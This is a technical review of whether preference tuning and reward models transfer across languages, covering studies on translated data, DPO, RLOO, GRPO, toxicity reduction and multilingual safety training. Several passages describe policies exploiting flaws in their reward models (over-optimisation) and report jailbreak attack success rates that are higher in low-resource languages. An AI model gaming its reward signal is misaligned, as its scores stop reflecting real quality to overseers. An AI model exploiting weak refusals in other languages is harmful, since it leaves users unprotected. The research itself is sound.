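The supervised examples are harder to replace than the ratings. Wu and colleagues trained some policies on summaries machine-translated from English instead of summaries originally written in the target language. They kept the English reward model and compared the results with an ordinary policy trained on original examples. Under best-of-n, the win rate in Turkish fell from 67.2% to 47.1%, with the reward model choosing among worse summaries.

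Part of that loss came from a mismatch in style, since the English examples summarised different kinds of articles. PPO did better because it can move the policy away from its starting point. With translated examples and the English reward model, it still produced better summaries than the ordinary policy in four of five languages, with win rates from 51.9% to 59.6%. In German, its win rate was only 28.8%.

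### Does a policy exploit a foreign reward model less?

A policy can learn to exploit flaws in its reward model during training, so that its score keeps rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. This is called over-optimisation. Wu and colleagues suggest that it explains why a foreign reward model sometimes beats a native one. Suppose Turkish raters happened to prefer summaries that contained certain Turkish words. A Turkish reward model may learn to reward those words, and a Turkish policy can easily use more of them. An English reward model may reward certain English words, but a Turkish policy rarely writes them.

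To test this, they measured how far each reward model's scores depended on individual words. They fitted a linear model to predict the score from a "bag of words", the words in a text without their order. On average, the words explained 65% of the variation in scores (an R-squared of 0.65) when reward models scored the language they were trained in, and 63% when they scored another.

The difference is in the predicted direction but very small. If individual words explain 63% of a foreign reward model's scores, a policy still has plenty of vocabulary to exploit. A reward model may also score a foreign language more erratically because it processes that language less well, which would lower R-squared without making the scores harder to exploit.

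Wu and colleagues' other evidence has similar problems. Foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the native reward model was the evaluator. They take this as a sign that the native reward model shares the native policy's bias. But under best-of-n, the native reward model had already picked the answers it scores highest, so no foreign reward model could beat it. They also cite the lower win rates of the translated reward models, but acknowledge that translation errors could have caused those.

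Two results count against the explanation. Policies that had moved further from their starting point did not tend to have lower win rates, and Wu and colleagues report observing no over-optimisation. The averages in the table above also show no net benefit from a foreign reward model. A foreign reward model may be both harder to exploit and less accurate, with the two effects cancelling out, but the experiment can't separate them.

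A simpler possible explanation for the success of English is that its reward model had more, and perhaps better, training data. With best-of-n and PaLM-2-L as the judge, the English reward model was the best source for every target language, including English itself. It was trained on 14,031 rated summaries, while the others had between 7,679 and 8,741. Wu and colleagues found that data size did not predict the order of the other languages, so it can't fully explain the results, but they also suggest that English annotators may have been more numerous and more careful. To test for over-optimisation, researchers could train for longer with both kinds of reward model and see whether human ratings peak earlier with the native one.

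### Why accuracy barely predicted usefulness

The native reward models classified 70.2% of the summaries in their own language correctly on average, compared with 66.7% for the foreign ones, but they produced no better policies. Wu and colleagues also ranked the six source languages for each target, once by accuracy and once by the win rate of the resulting policy. The two rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.1, which means they agreed on about 55% of pairs of source languages, when guessing would give 50%.

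Of the six reward models, the English one was the least accurate on German summaries, at 62.2%, and the German one was the most accurate, at 71.0%. But best-of-n selection with the English model produced better German summaries than selection with the German model.

One likely reason is that the accuracy test required the reward model to label individual summaries as good or bad using a fixed threshold, while best-of-n only requires it to rank summaries of the same document. If the reward model scored every German summary too low, it would label many good ones as bad, but it could still rank 64 summaries of the same document perfectly.

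The texts also differed. The accuracy test used summaries from the Seahorse dataset, while in best-of-n the reward model had to pick the best of 64 summaries from one policy, and those may be much more alike. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly reports that, in reinforcement learning, reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but inaccurate on the policy's own answers trained policies poorly, and the policies tended to exploit them.

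The same paper shows that a policy can improve slowly even when its reward model is perfectly accurate. If the reward model gives almost the same score to all of the policy's outputs, the training signal is weak, and a less accurate reward model with more varied scores can raise quality faster. Low variance could therefore affect PPO but not best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Since Wu and colleagues found a tau of 0.1 with both methods, low variance can't be the full explanation.

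Noise probably explains part of why the correlation is weak. The accuracies within a target language mostly differ by a few points, people often disagree about the ratings, and each ranking contains only six source languages. The weak correlation is a good reason not to choose a source language by small differences in accuracy. Accuracy still matters, because a reward model that ranked at random could not have improved the policies.

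### Choosing pairs from a policy's own answers

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) applied the approach to newer chat models. They machine-translated 20,000 English instructions into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The policy, either EuroLLM-9B or the smaller aya-3B, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored them. The reward model's preference training was only in English, but it has a multilingual base model and picks the better answer 88.2% of the time on M-RewardBench.

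The next step turns the scores into pairs for DPO. The preferred answer is the one with the highest score. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to μ − 2σ, where μ is the mean of the 64 scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, the rejected answer is the one that scores closest to 4. That answer is clearly worse than most, but not necessarily the worst. The rule comes from earlier work in English, which found that it made better training pairs than always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer.

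Zhang and colleagues, like Hong and colleagues, used English reward models to choose pairs for DPO. The reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt, so a constant bonus for Danish doesn't change the ranking when both answers are in Danish.

They trained some policies on one language and others on all seven together, including English. In the multilingual version, the two answers in a pair can be in different languages, so if the reward model scores one language higher, that could affect which answer is preferred. The risk seems small here, since the average scores for EuroLLM-9B's answers differed between languages by at most about 0.9 points, while the standard deviation within a language was about 6. When the two languages differ, the prompt should be in the language of the preferred answer. When it was in the language of the rejected answer instead, EuroLLM-9B lost up to 4.7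 points on a language's tests.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the policies on EuroEval, a collection of tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. After multilingual DPO, EuroLLM-9B gained 0.3 to 1.2 points in five of the seven languages, stayed level in Dutch and lost 1.3 points in Italian. The changes for aya-3B ranged from −0.5 to +0.6. Across the single-language and multilingual runs, the paper reports 11 gains out of 14 for aya-3B, but its table shows seven. Supervised training on the translated dataset lowered EuroLLM-9B's scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points across the seven languages, so the main advantage of DPO on these tests is that it does little damage.

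The gains were larger on open-ended prompts. Zhang and colleagues used 498 prompts per language from m-ArenaHard 2.1 and adjusted the win rates for answer length. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, EuroLLM-9B beat its original version in all seven languages, with win rates from 53.8% to 58.4%. It also won in every language with Magistral-Small as the judge, but the win rates were mostly lower, from 51.1% to 56.9%.

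The judges disagreed more about aya-3B. The table gives the win rate of the DPO version against the original, in per cent.

| Language | Qwen3.6 as judge | Magistral as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| German | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Spanish | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| Danish | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Italian | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| French | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| English | 55.5 | 47.4 |

In Danish and English, Qwen3.6 preferred the new version and Magistral the old one. Qwen3.6 is more accurate on M-RewardBench, averaging 90.8% against Magistral's 78.9%, which is a reason to give it more weight. But the reward model that chose the training pairs also comes from the Qwen family. The policy may have learned to write answers that Qwen models rate highly, and a Qwen judge would then overstate the improvement. Human raters could resolve this, but Zhang and colleagues did not use any.

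They also trained EuroLLM-9B separately on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. The model gave better answers after DPO in all four languages, with the largest gains in Galician and Welsh. This is encouraging for languages with few preference labels, though all four use the Latin script and the policy received prompts in each of them. However, *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indic languages.

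### A policy can write better than its judge

A reward model may understand a language well enough to compare answers but still write it badly. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) asked whether training with such a reward model would worsen a policy's writing style. They worked on Bokmål, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, which has no instruction dataset written by native speakers.

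Their policy was NorMistral 11B, a version of Mistral Nemo further pretrained on Norwegian. They first trained it briefly on 1,000 English conversations so that it would respond to instructions. They then gave it machine-translated Norwegian prompts, and it generated eight answers to each. The ordinary chat version of Mistral Nemo scored every answer from 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness. They used these scores to train the policy with a method similar to GRPO.

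For comparison, a second policy was trained from the same starting model to imitate machine-translated answers to the same prompts. Five native speakers then compared the two policies and Mistral Nemo on 100 prompts, judging only the fluency of the answers. A tie counted as half a win for each side.

The policy trained with reinforcement learning had a win rate of 67.5% against the one trained to imitate translations. About a third of these comparisons were ties, so it won roughly half of them outright and lost about a sixth. Against Mistral Nemo, the model that had scored its answers, its win rate was 91.8%.

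Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with seven other judges. They measured fluency with an automatic scorer, which matched the native speakers' clear preferences 85.5% of the time. The judges' own fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2 on a scale of 100, but every policy scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between a judge's fluency and that of the policy trained with it was 0.067.

The policy kept its fluency because it trained on its own answers. It had learned natural Norwegian in pretraining, and reinforcement learning only made some of its answers more likely. The judge scored those answers, so the policy never had to imitate the judge's Norwegian. Imitating translations did change how the policy wrote, because it made phrases that follow English patterns more likely. Translating just the 1,000 conversations used in the first stage lowered the final policy's fluency from 94.2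 to 91.0.

Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the choice between supervised training and reinforcement learning. They trained EuroLLM-9B to imitate only the highest-scoring of its own 64 answers. In the multilingual version, this changed its EuroEval results by −2.7 to +5.0 points. When it imitated aya-3B's best answers instead, it lost 3.4 to 10.3 points. The smaller model's answers were probably also worse, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the answers' source from that of their quality.

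The Norwegian study is less informative about whether preference training transfers. Its judges were general language models following written instructions, with no reward training on English comparisons. They also saw a human-written English reference answer, which makes judging much easier. The native speakers rated only fluency, so their ratings don't show which policy gave more helpful answers.

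### What the policies had seen

None of these studies used preference labels in the target language, but their policies were still exposed to that language. The table shows where it appeared after pretraining. For Wu and colleagues, the table covers only the foreign pairings.

| Experiment | Supervised examples in the target language | Prompts in the target language during optimisation |
|---|---|---|
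| Wu and colleagues, main tests | original | original, for PPO |
| Wu and colleagues, without original examples | machine-translated | original, for PPO |
| Samuel and colleagues | none | machine-translated |
| Zhang and colleagues, trained languages | chosen by the base model's developer | machine-translated |
| Zhang and colleagues, held-out languages | chosen by the base model's developer | none |

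The language of the training prompts can make a large difference. After training on English conversations, the Norwegian policy often replied in English to short Norwegian prompts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on Norwegian prompts, it always replied in Norwegian. The judge's instructions capped the score of an English reply at 2 out of 10. Training on English prompts would not have given the policy this correction.

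Only the last row of the table shows whether the policy's own training transfers. Zhang and colleagues took the EuroLLM-9B policies that they had trained on seven languages and tested them in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish. The table gives the change in EuroEval points.

| Held-out language | Supervised training on translations | Imitating its own best answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | −5.7 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
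| Portuguese | −8.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Swedish | −5.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

The damage from supervised training clearly carried over to the new languages. The benefit of DPO was much smaller and appeared on only seven of the 11 tests. These languages are also an easy test of transfer, because Norwegian and Swedish are close to Danish, and Portuguese is close to Spanish.

Zhang and colleagues also tested policy transfer more directly by training EuroLLM-9B with DPO on English alone. The model gained 1.8 points in Danish, 0.9 in German and 0.2 each in Spanish and French, but lost 0.1 in Dutch and 0.7 in Italian. Training on translated prompts in the tested language did better in four of the six languages, with an average gain of 0.9 points against 0.4. But that higher average depends on a gain of 3.6 points in Italian, which had only three tests and gave erratic results throughout the study. Without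 Italian, the English-only policy had the higher average gain, 0.6 points against 0.3.

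## Does preference tuning in a few languages improve a policy's answers in others?

Preference tuning in one or a few languages usually improves a policy's answers in others, but the gain depends heavily on the training method and on what the policy has to learn. Zhang and colleagues found only small gains in other languages from English-only DPO. In an earlier experiment, online reinforcement learning with prompts in five languages improved answers in 18 other languages as much as in those five. English-only training can make a policy far less toxic in other languages, but it teaches the policy to refuse harmful requests much less reliably.

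### One, five or 23 training languages

Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, varied the number of training languages while keeping the amount of data fixed. Their policy was Aya 23 8B, which had pretraining and supervised examples in 23 languages but no preference tuning. "Unseen" therefore refers only to the last stage. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, translated them into the other 22 languages and built four training sets:

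- 50,000 prompts in English
- 10,000 prompts each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese
- about 2,200 prompts in each of the 23 languages, again 50,000 in total
- 10,000 prompts in each of the 23 languages, 230,000 in total

Each prompt came with two answers. Command R+, a multilingual model from Cohere, wrote one in the language of the prompt. Command, an older and mainly English model, wrote the other in English, and the team translated it where necessary. A Cohere reward model then chose the better answer, rejecting the translated one 91% of the time.

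DPO used these fixed pairs. In the online method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the policy generates new answers during training. Here it generated two per prompt, and the same reward model scored them. Each answer's weight in the update is its score minus the other's. If the answers score 3 and 1, the weights are +2 and −2, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

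GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original Aya on 200 prompts per language. It could declare a tie, so a policy can win fewer than half of the comparisons and still be better than the original. The table gives the results for unseen languages in per cent, where net gain is wins minus losses.

| Training | Unseen languages | Win | Tie | Loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
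| DPO, English only | 22 | 42.9 | 16.2 | 40.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO, five languages | 18 | 43.3 | 17.2 | 39.5 | 3.8 |
| RLOO, English only | 22 | 46.3 | 14.4 | 39.3 | 7.3 |
| RLOO, five languages | 18 | 54.9 | 9.6 | 35.5 | 19.4 |

All four policies won more often than they lost. If a tie counted as half a win, the win rates would range from 51.0% for English-only DPO to 59.7% for RLOO on five languages. In the third row, the win rate minus the loss rate doesn't quite equal the net gain of 7.3. The averages over all 23 languages support the net gain, so the loss rate is probably slightly too high.

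The DPO gains are too small to be certain of. With 200 prompts in each of 22 languages, the margin of error on the net gain would be almost three points even if all the comparisons were independent, which they aren't, because every language uses translations of the same prompts.

The set of unseen languages also shrinks from 22 to 18 between the two mixtures, because Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese move into the training data. Dang and colleagues give only averages for these runs, not results by language. Still, the change of set can't plausibly explain all of RLOO's improvement, because the English-only policy would have had to win just 8% of the comparisons in those four languages. For DPO, a win rate of 41% would be enough, so its rise from 42.9% to 43.3% isn't evidence that training on more languages helps.

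### Did the trained languages gain more?

A policy that transfers well should improve about as much in unseen languages as in its training languages. The next table compares the net gains. The figures for the four other training languages are calculated from the published averages, with a margin of error of about six points.

| Training | English | Four other training languages | Unseen languages |
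|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | 18.5 | – | 2.0 |
| DPO, five languages | 22.0 | about 4 | 3.8 |
| RLOO, English only | 9.0 | – | 7.3 |
| RLOO, five languages | 25.0 | about 13 | 19.4 |

With RLOO, policies did not appear to need prompts in a language to improve in it. The English-only policy improved nearly as much in other languages as in English. After training on five languages, the policy's average net gain was 19.4 points in the unseen languages and about 16 in the trained ones. Spreading the same 50,000 prompts over all 23 languages gave an average gain of 16.0 points, no better than the 18.6 from five languages.

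DPO improved English far more than any other language. It did little for Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, even though they made up four fifths of its training data, so poor transfer can't fully explain its weak result on unseen languages. Wider coverage did help, raising DPO's average gain to 9.9 points with 50,000 prompts spread over 23 languages, and to 11.2 with 230,000 prompts.

The English results also affect how to interpret RLOO's gains from training on five languages instead of one. The five-language policy was trained on a fifth as many English prompts as the English-only policy, yet its net gain in English was 25.0 points, compared with 9.0. The English-only run may have gone badly, or a mixture of languages may make training better in general. With only 200 English test prompts, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 13 points. Repeated runs would show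 whether the five-language policy's advantage is real.

When Dang and colleagues tested summarisation in 15 languages, RLOO also improved more with more training languages. Its average net gain was 22.2 points with English-only training, 34.9 with five languages and 45.4 with all 23. These averages mix languages seen and unseen in training, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase came from transfer.

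The reward model is proprietary, and Dang and colleagues don't say which languages its preference labels covered. It agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.9% of answer pairs in English and on 87.3% across the 23 languages. Its language coverage hardly matters for the English-only runs, because it judged only English answers, so the gains in other languages had to come through the policy's own weights. In the five-language runs, it also judged Turkish and Vietnamese answers and may have been trained on labels in those languages, so a developer who has only English labels can't assume the same result.

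More data did not always help. The RLOO run with 230,000 prompts got markedly worse after half a pass through the data, and its best version was no better than the one trained on 50,000. Dang and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, which could be easier with more languages and prompts.

### Is online training the reason?

RLOO's win rate in unseen languages was 3.4 percentage points higher than DPO's after English-only training and 11.6 points higher after training in five languages. Dang and colleagues conclude that sampling new answers during training helps a policy generalise beyond its training prompts. In direct comparisons, RLOO also did better than DPO on average across the 23 languages with every training set. The exception was English after English-only training, where the DPO policy won 46.5% of the comparisons and the RLOO policy 37.5%.

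However, the experiment changed both the training algorithm and the source of the answers. The DPO policy learned from answers that Command and Command R+ had generated, while the RLOO policy learned from its own. Either difference could explain the advantage.

Results from Zhang and colleagues weakly suggest that the gains may depend on the source of the answers used for tuning. On Danish tests, offline DPO on the policy's own answers gained about 0.6 points, while an online version stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. When they replaced the policy's own answers with those of aya-3B, the average gain from offline multilingual DPO over seven languages fell from 0.4 to 0.2 points. These are tiny differences on tests of knowledge and reading. The online comparison, which Zhang and colleagues call suggestive, covers only one language and uses 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

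They also propose that online training does worse when the reward model is separate from the policy, because the policy keeps adapting to the reward model's biases. Dang and colleagues also used a separate reward model, but their online method did better. Their longest RLOO run did collapse, which fits the proposal, so whether online training does worse may depend on how long it lasts.

### Later experiments

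Aya 23 is now an old model, so its win rates are best read as a record of what this training did in 2024. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) compares offline and online training on two small but somewhat newer models. Its online baseline is GRPO. The paper also introduces LRPO, a variant in which the policy answers each question in several languages and a separate component learns which languages earn the highest rewards. The table shows the change in average score on tests of cultural knowledge, mathematics and general knowledge.

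| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, trained languages | Llama 3.2 1B, unseen | Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained languages | Qwen2.5 1.5B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| GRPO | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| LRPO | +0.8 | +1.3 | +5.1 | +0.5 |

Every method improved the unseen languages a little, and GRPO still beat DPO there by only 0.2 points. Larger gains in the trained languages did not lead to larger gains in the unseen ones. LRPO raised Qwen's average by 5.1 points in the trained languages but by only 0.5 in the unseen ones. On the larger Gemma 3 4B, DPO raised scores by 0.2 points in the trained languages and lowered them by 0.2 in the unseen ones.

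These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because Guo and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity to a reference answer instead of using a reward model trained on preferences. Most of the tests also have a single correct answer, and a policy can become more helpful in conversation without learning new facts.

Preference data from other languages can also prepare a policy to learn a new one quickly. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, looked for starting weights that improve as much as possible after one training step in any language. If ω stands for the weights, α for the size of the step and L(ω; t) for the preference loss in language t, they minimise:

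E[ L( ω − α∇L(ω; t); t ) ]

E is the average over the training languages, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The inner bracket contains the weights after one step in language t, so the method evaluates the starting weights by the loss after that step. When α is zero, this becomes ordinary training on all the languages together.

Lin and colleagues then trained the resulting policy on a small number of comparisons in a target language. In one test, they trained BLOOM 7.1B on one of three groups of four languages, then on 100 French comparisons. The groups were Romance languages; Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi; and Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. The policy's French answers improved about equally with all three. If preference training mainly taught the policy vocabulary or grammar, the Romance group should have helped most.

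Most of the benefit on their smallest model came from having other languages at all. With 4,000 comparisons in the target language, a Gemma model of 270 million parameters had these win rates against its untrained version, in per cent:

| Target language | Target language only | Ordinary training on other languages first | Meta-learning on other languages first |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 56.2 | 65.7 | 66.6 |
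| Catalan | 61.4 | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| Romanian | 71.4 | 84.5 | 87.0 |

Results for the larger BLOOM model were less consistent. With 8,000 French comparisons, ordinary training on other languages beforehand lowered its win rate from 64.9% to 56.9%. A reward model trained on the same family of preference data judged all these tests, and neither people nor an independent model checked its judgments. French is also a high-resource language, so the finding about distance may not extend to languages that make up little of the policy's training data.

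### English training that reduces toxicity in 17 languages

The largest effects of English-only training come from a narrower task, reducing toxicity. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They gave the models prompts in 17 languages designed to provoke toxic text and sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic, according to an automatic classifier.

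| Model | Before | After English-only DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of their parameters but all of the parameters in the two smaller models. Tuning also had drawbacks. It raised the perplexity of every model's text, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, from 18.7 to 23.7 for mGPT. The larger Llama and Aya models also wrote less varied text. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) reports similar drawbacks from supervised training, including a loss of general knowledge in Aya 23 8B.

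Li and colleagues explain the transfer by looking inside mGPT. Each layer of the model has a block of neurons whose combined output is:

output = Σ a(uⱼ · x) vⱼ

The vector x represents the text so far. The vector uⱼ determines which texts activate neuron j, the function a turns the match between x and uⱼ into an activation, and the neuron then adds vⱼ to the model's internal state. If vⱼ makes obscene words more likely in several languages, and hostile text in those languages matches uⱼ, English training that lowers this neuron's activation will lower it in the other languages too.

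To find such neurons, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on English comments and picked the 100 neurons whose vⱼ most resembled the classifier's toxicity direction. Of these, 36 were active when mGPT continued the English prompts. Several promoted related words in many languages, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian. When the researchers lowered the activation of only these 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons, average toxicity over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English also lowered their activation in every language.

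This is good evidence that a small shared set of neurons drives toxic text across languages. The evidence that DPO works mainly through them is weaker, because DPO changed the rest of the model too. A stronger test would be to restore the 36 activations to their pre-DPO values and check whether the toxicity returns.

The explanation also implies that if a model represents Korean sentences very differently from their English translations, Korean text will match uⱼ less well and transfer should be weak. Li and colleagues measured how often a sentence could be matched to its English translation using mGPT's representations. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least and had the least pretraining text.

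### Is it easier to suppress a behaviour than to write a better answer?

Dang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both trained Aya 23 8B with DPO on English data alone, which allows a rough comparison. Dang and colleagues found a net gain of 18.5 points for English chat and 2.0 for chat in other languages. Li and colleagues found that the frequency of toxic output over 17 languages fell by more than half. These results fit the idea that suppressing a behavior transfers more easily than improving answers. To stop writing insults, a model only has to do less of something it already does in every language, while a more helpful Turkish answer may need facts and phrasing that English training doesn't supply.

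The comparison is rough because a win rate and a toxicity rate use different scales, and a model can become less toxic by changing the subject or writing less coherent text. RLOO also transferred well on ordinary chat, so better answers can carry over to other languages with a different training method.

Refusals are harder to reconcile with this idea, because refusing a harmful request also suppresses a behaviour, but Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found little transfer from English when models were trained to refuse. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that safety training does not transfer reliably from English.

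One possible reason is that the model must recognise a request as harmful before refusing it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal signal associated with refusal when models read harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, the signal was less than 10% as strong as in English.

The internal mechanism for refusing may still transfer between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) studied refusal in English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using directions in a model's internal states that can strengthen or weaken refusals. Directions from languages in which the model had good or partial safety alignment worked broadly across the others. Directions from languages in which it was badly misaligned did not work reliably in any language. Together,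 the two studies suggest that a model can refuse in a low-resource language but often fails to detect that it should.

Toxicity reduction may transfer more easily because the wording of an insulting prompt is enough to activate the relevant neurons. But Li and colleagues tested only mid- and high-resource languages, so some of the contrast with Twi or Amharic comes from the languages rather than the task.

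### The safety margin is larger in English

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured the weakness of refusals outside English and built a training method on it. They gave each model a harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer, and calculated a reward gap:

gap = log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x) / |y⁻|

Here y⁺ is the safe answer, y⁻ is the unsafe one, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. Unlike DPO's implicit reward, this gap needs no reference model. A gap of 1.58 means the policy gives the safe answer's tokens a geometric average probability about 4.9 times that of the unsafe answer's tokens. A gap of 0.04 means the two averages are almost equal.

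The table shows the average gap over 100 prompts, followed by the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The prompts were translated into other languages with Google Translate.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 / 9 | 2.32 / 0 | 1.87 / 13 |
| Chinese | 0.36 / 22 | 0.69 / 9 | 1.81 / 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 / 15 | 0.76 / 4 | 0.78 / 20 |
| Korean | 0.29 / 50 | 0.44 / 14 | 0.69 / 21 |
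| Bengali | 0.04 / 55 | 0.42 / 24 | 0.14 / 69 |
| Swahili | 0.05 / 57 | 0.41 / 26 | 0.20 / 98 |

Languages with smaller gaps were generally easier to attack. Some of the difference in gaps may come from tokenization. Bengali words often split into many tokens, and the later ones are easy to predict in any answer, which shrinks a per-token average. The attack rates don't depend on tokenization, and they show the same weakness.

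Multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO) uses the English reward gap as a target for the other languages. For each pair of answers, it minimises the squared difference between β times the gap in the target language and the original model's gap in English. With β at 1, a Bengali gap of 0.04 and an English gap of 1.58 give a loss of 2.37. A second term keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts close to their original values.

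Zhao and colleagues trained on 100 English pairs and their translations into six languages. The table shows the percentage of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B that succeeded in MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts.

| Language | Original | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
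| Swahili | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 |

The average fell from 31.9% to 14.7% with DPO and to 5.5% with MPO. (The paper gives 5.98% for MPO, but its figures for the six languages average 5.5%.) Gemma 2 started safer and improved less, from 11.0% to 6.8%. Scores for general ability in the target languages changed little, except that Llama's mathematics score rose from 40.1% to 44.7%.

Zhao and colleagues found only limited gains when they gave every pair the same target, the average English gap of 1.58. When they used the Bengali gaps as targets instead, the average attack rate rose to 58.2%, well above the original model's.

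Every language in the table had translated training pairs, so MPO does not test transfer to unseen languages. It uses the English policy to set how strongly one answer should be preferred to another, which makes that policy act much like a reward model. Training in another language still requires examples in that language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) likewise found that safety training on high-resource languages alone did worse than training that included other languages, although the high-resource training still cut the attack success rate for Gemma 2 9B to 1.16% on one multilingual benchmark.

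The English gap is a less useful guide outside safety. When Guo and colleagues applied MPO to general tasks with Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average score fell by 0.5 points in the trained languages and rose by 0.3 in the unseen ones.

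## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers carry over to other languages?

Training a policy on problems whose answers a program can check usually raises its accuracy in other languages too, often by most of the gain that training directly in those languages would give. Experiments of this kind are the strongest evidence that policies transfer, but they mostly test reasoning. The program checks a final answer, usually a number or a short string, and the policy can do its working in English. A policy can therefore get better at solving Korean problems without getting any better at writing Korean. One large model began to answer mostly in English when asked questions in Indian languages.

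### Eleven training languages and a checkable reward

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with GRPO, usually on one language at a time. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families and had one to eight billion parameters. Three were Qwen3 base models, which had only been pretrained. Their developers had already post-trained the other six.

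The training languages were English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. Further runs used a mix of all eleven for training. Italian, Korean and Portuguese were used only for testing.

The problems came from templates that can generate unlimited puzzles in arithmetic, logic, geometry and similar areas. The policies trained on 62 kinds of puzzle, and another 30 kinds were used only for testing. Each kind of puzzle became harder once the policy had solved more than 70% of its last 32 attempts at it. This adjustment matters across languages because a puzzle at the right level in English may be too hard in Telugu, and GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails.

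A correct answer earned 1 point, plus 0.5 for following the required format and 0.5 for reasoning in a chosen language. A wrong answer earned nothing, even if it met both conditions, so the bonuses could only favour one correct answer over another. Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a puzzle. Two are correct and earn both bonuses, one is correct but earns only the format bonus because it reasons in the wrong language, and five are wrong. The scores are 2, 2, 1.5 and five zeros, with a mean of 0.69. This version of GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the first two answers get +1.31 each, the third gets +0.81, and each wrong answer gets −0.69.

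The table shows some of the results on new puzzles of the 62 kinds used in training. Each figure is the percentage-point gain over the original model, averaged over the nine models. All these runs rewarded reasoning in English, whatever the language of the prompt.

| Training language | English | French | Spanish | Telugu | Swahili | Italian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 17.3 | 22.1 | 23.5 |
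| French | 23.0 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 31.2 | 20.5 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 32.2 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| All eleven | 23.8 | 23.2 | 24.2 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 26.6 |

Training in each language improved results in every other language. On French puzzles, training in Spanish scored within a point of training in French. Korean gained more than 20 points in every row, even though it is a harder test of transfer than Italian or Portuguese, which have close relatives among the training languages.

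Accuracy in Swahili depends much more on same-language training data. Training in Swahili raised it by 32.2 points, and training in Telugu, the next-best single language, raised it by 20.5. English training achieved 85% of the possible gain in French but only 54% in Swahili. Even the mixed run, in which about one prompt in eleven was in Swahili, did hardly better on Swahili than training in Telugu alone.

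### What the averages combine

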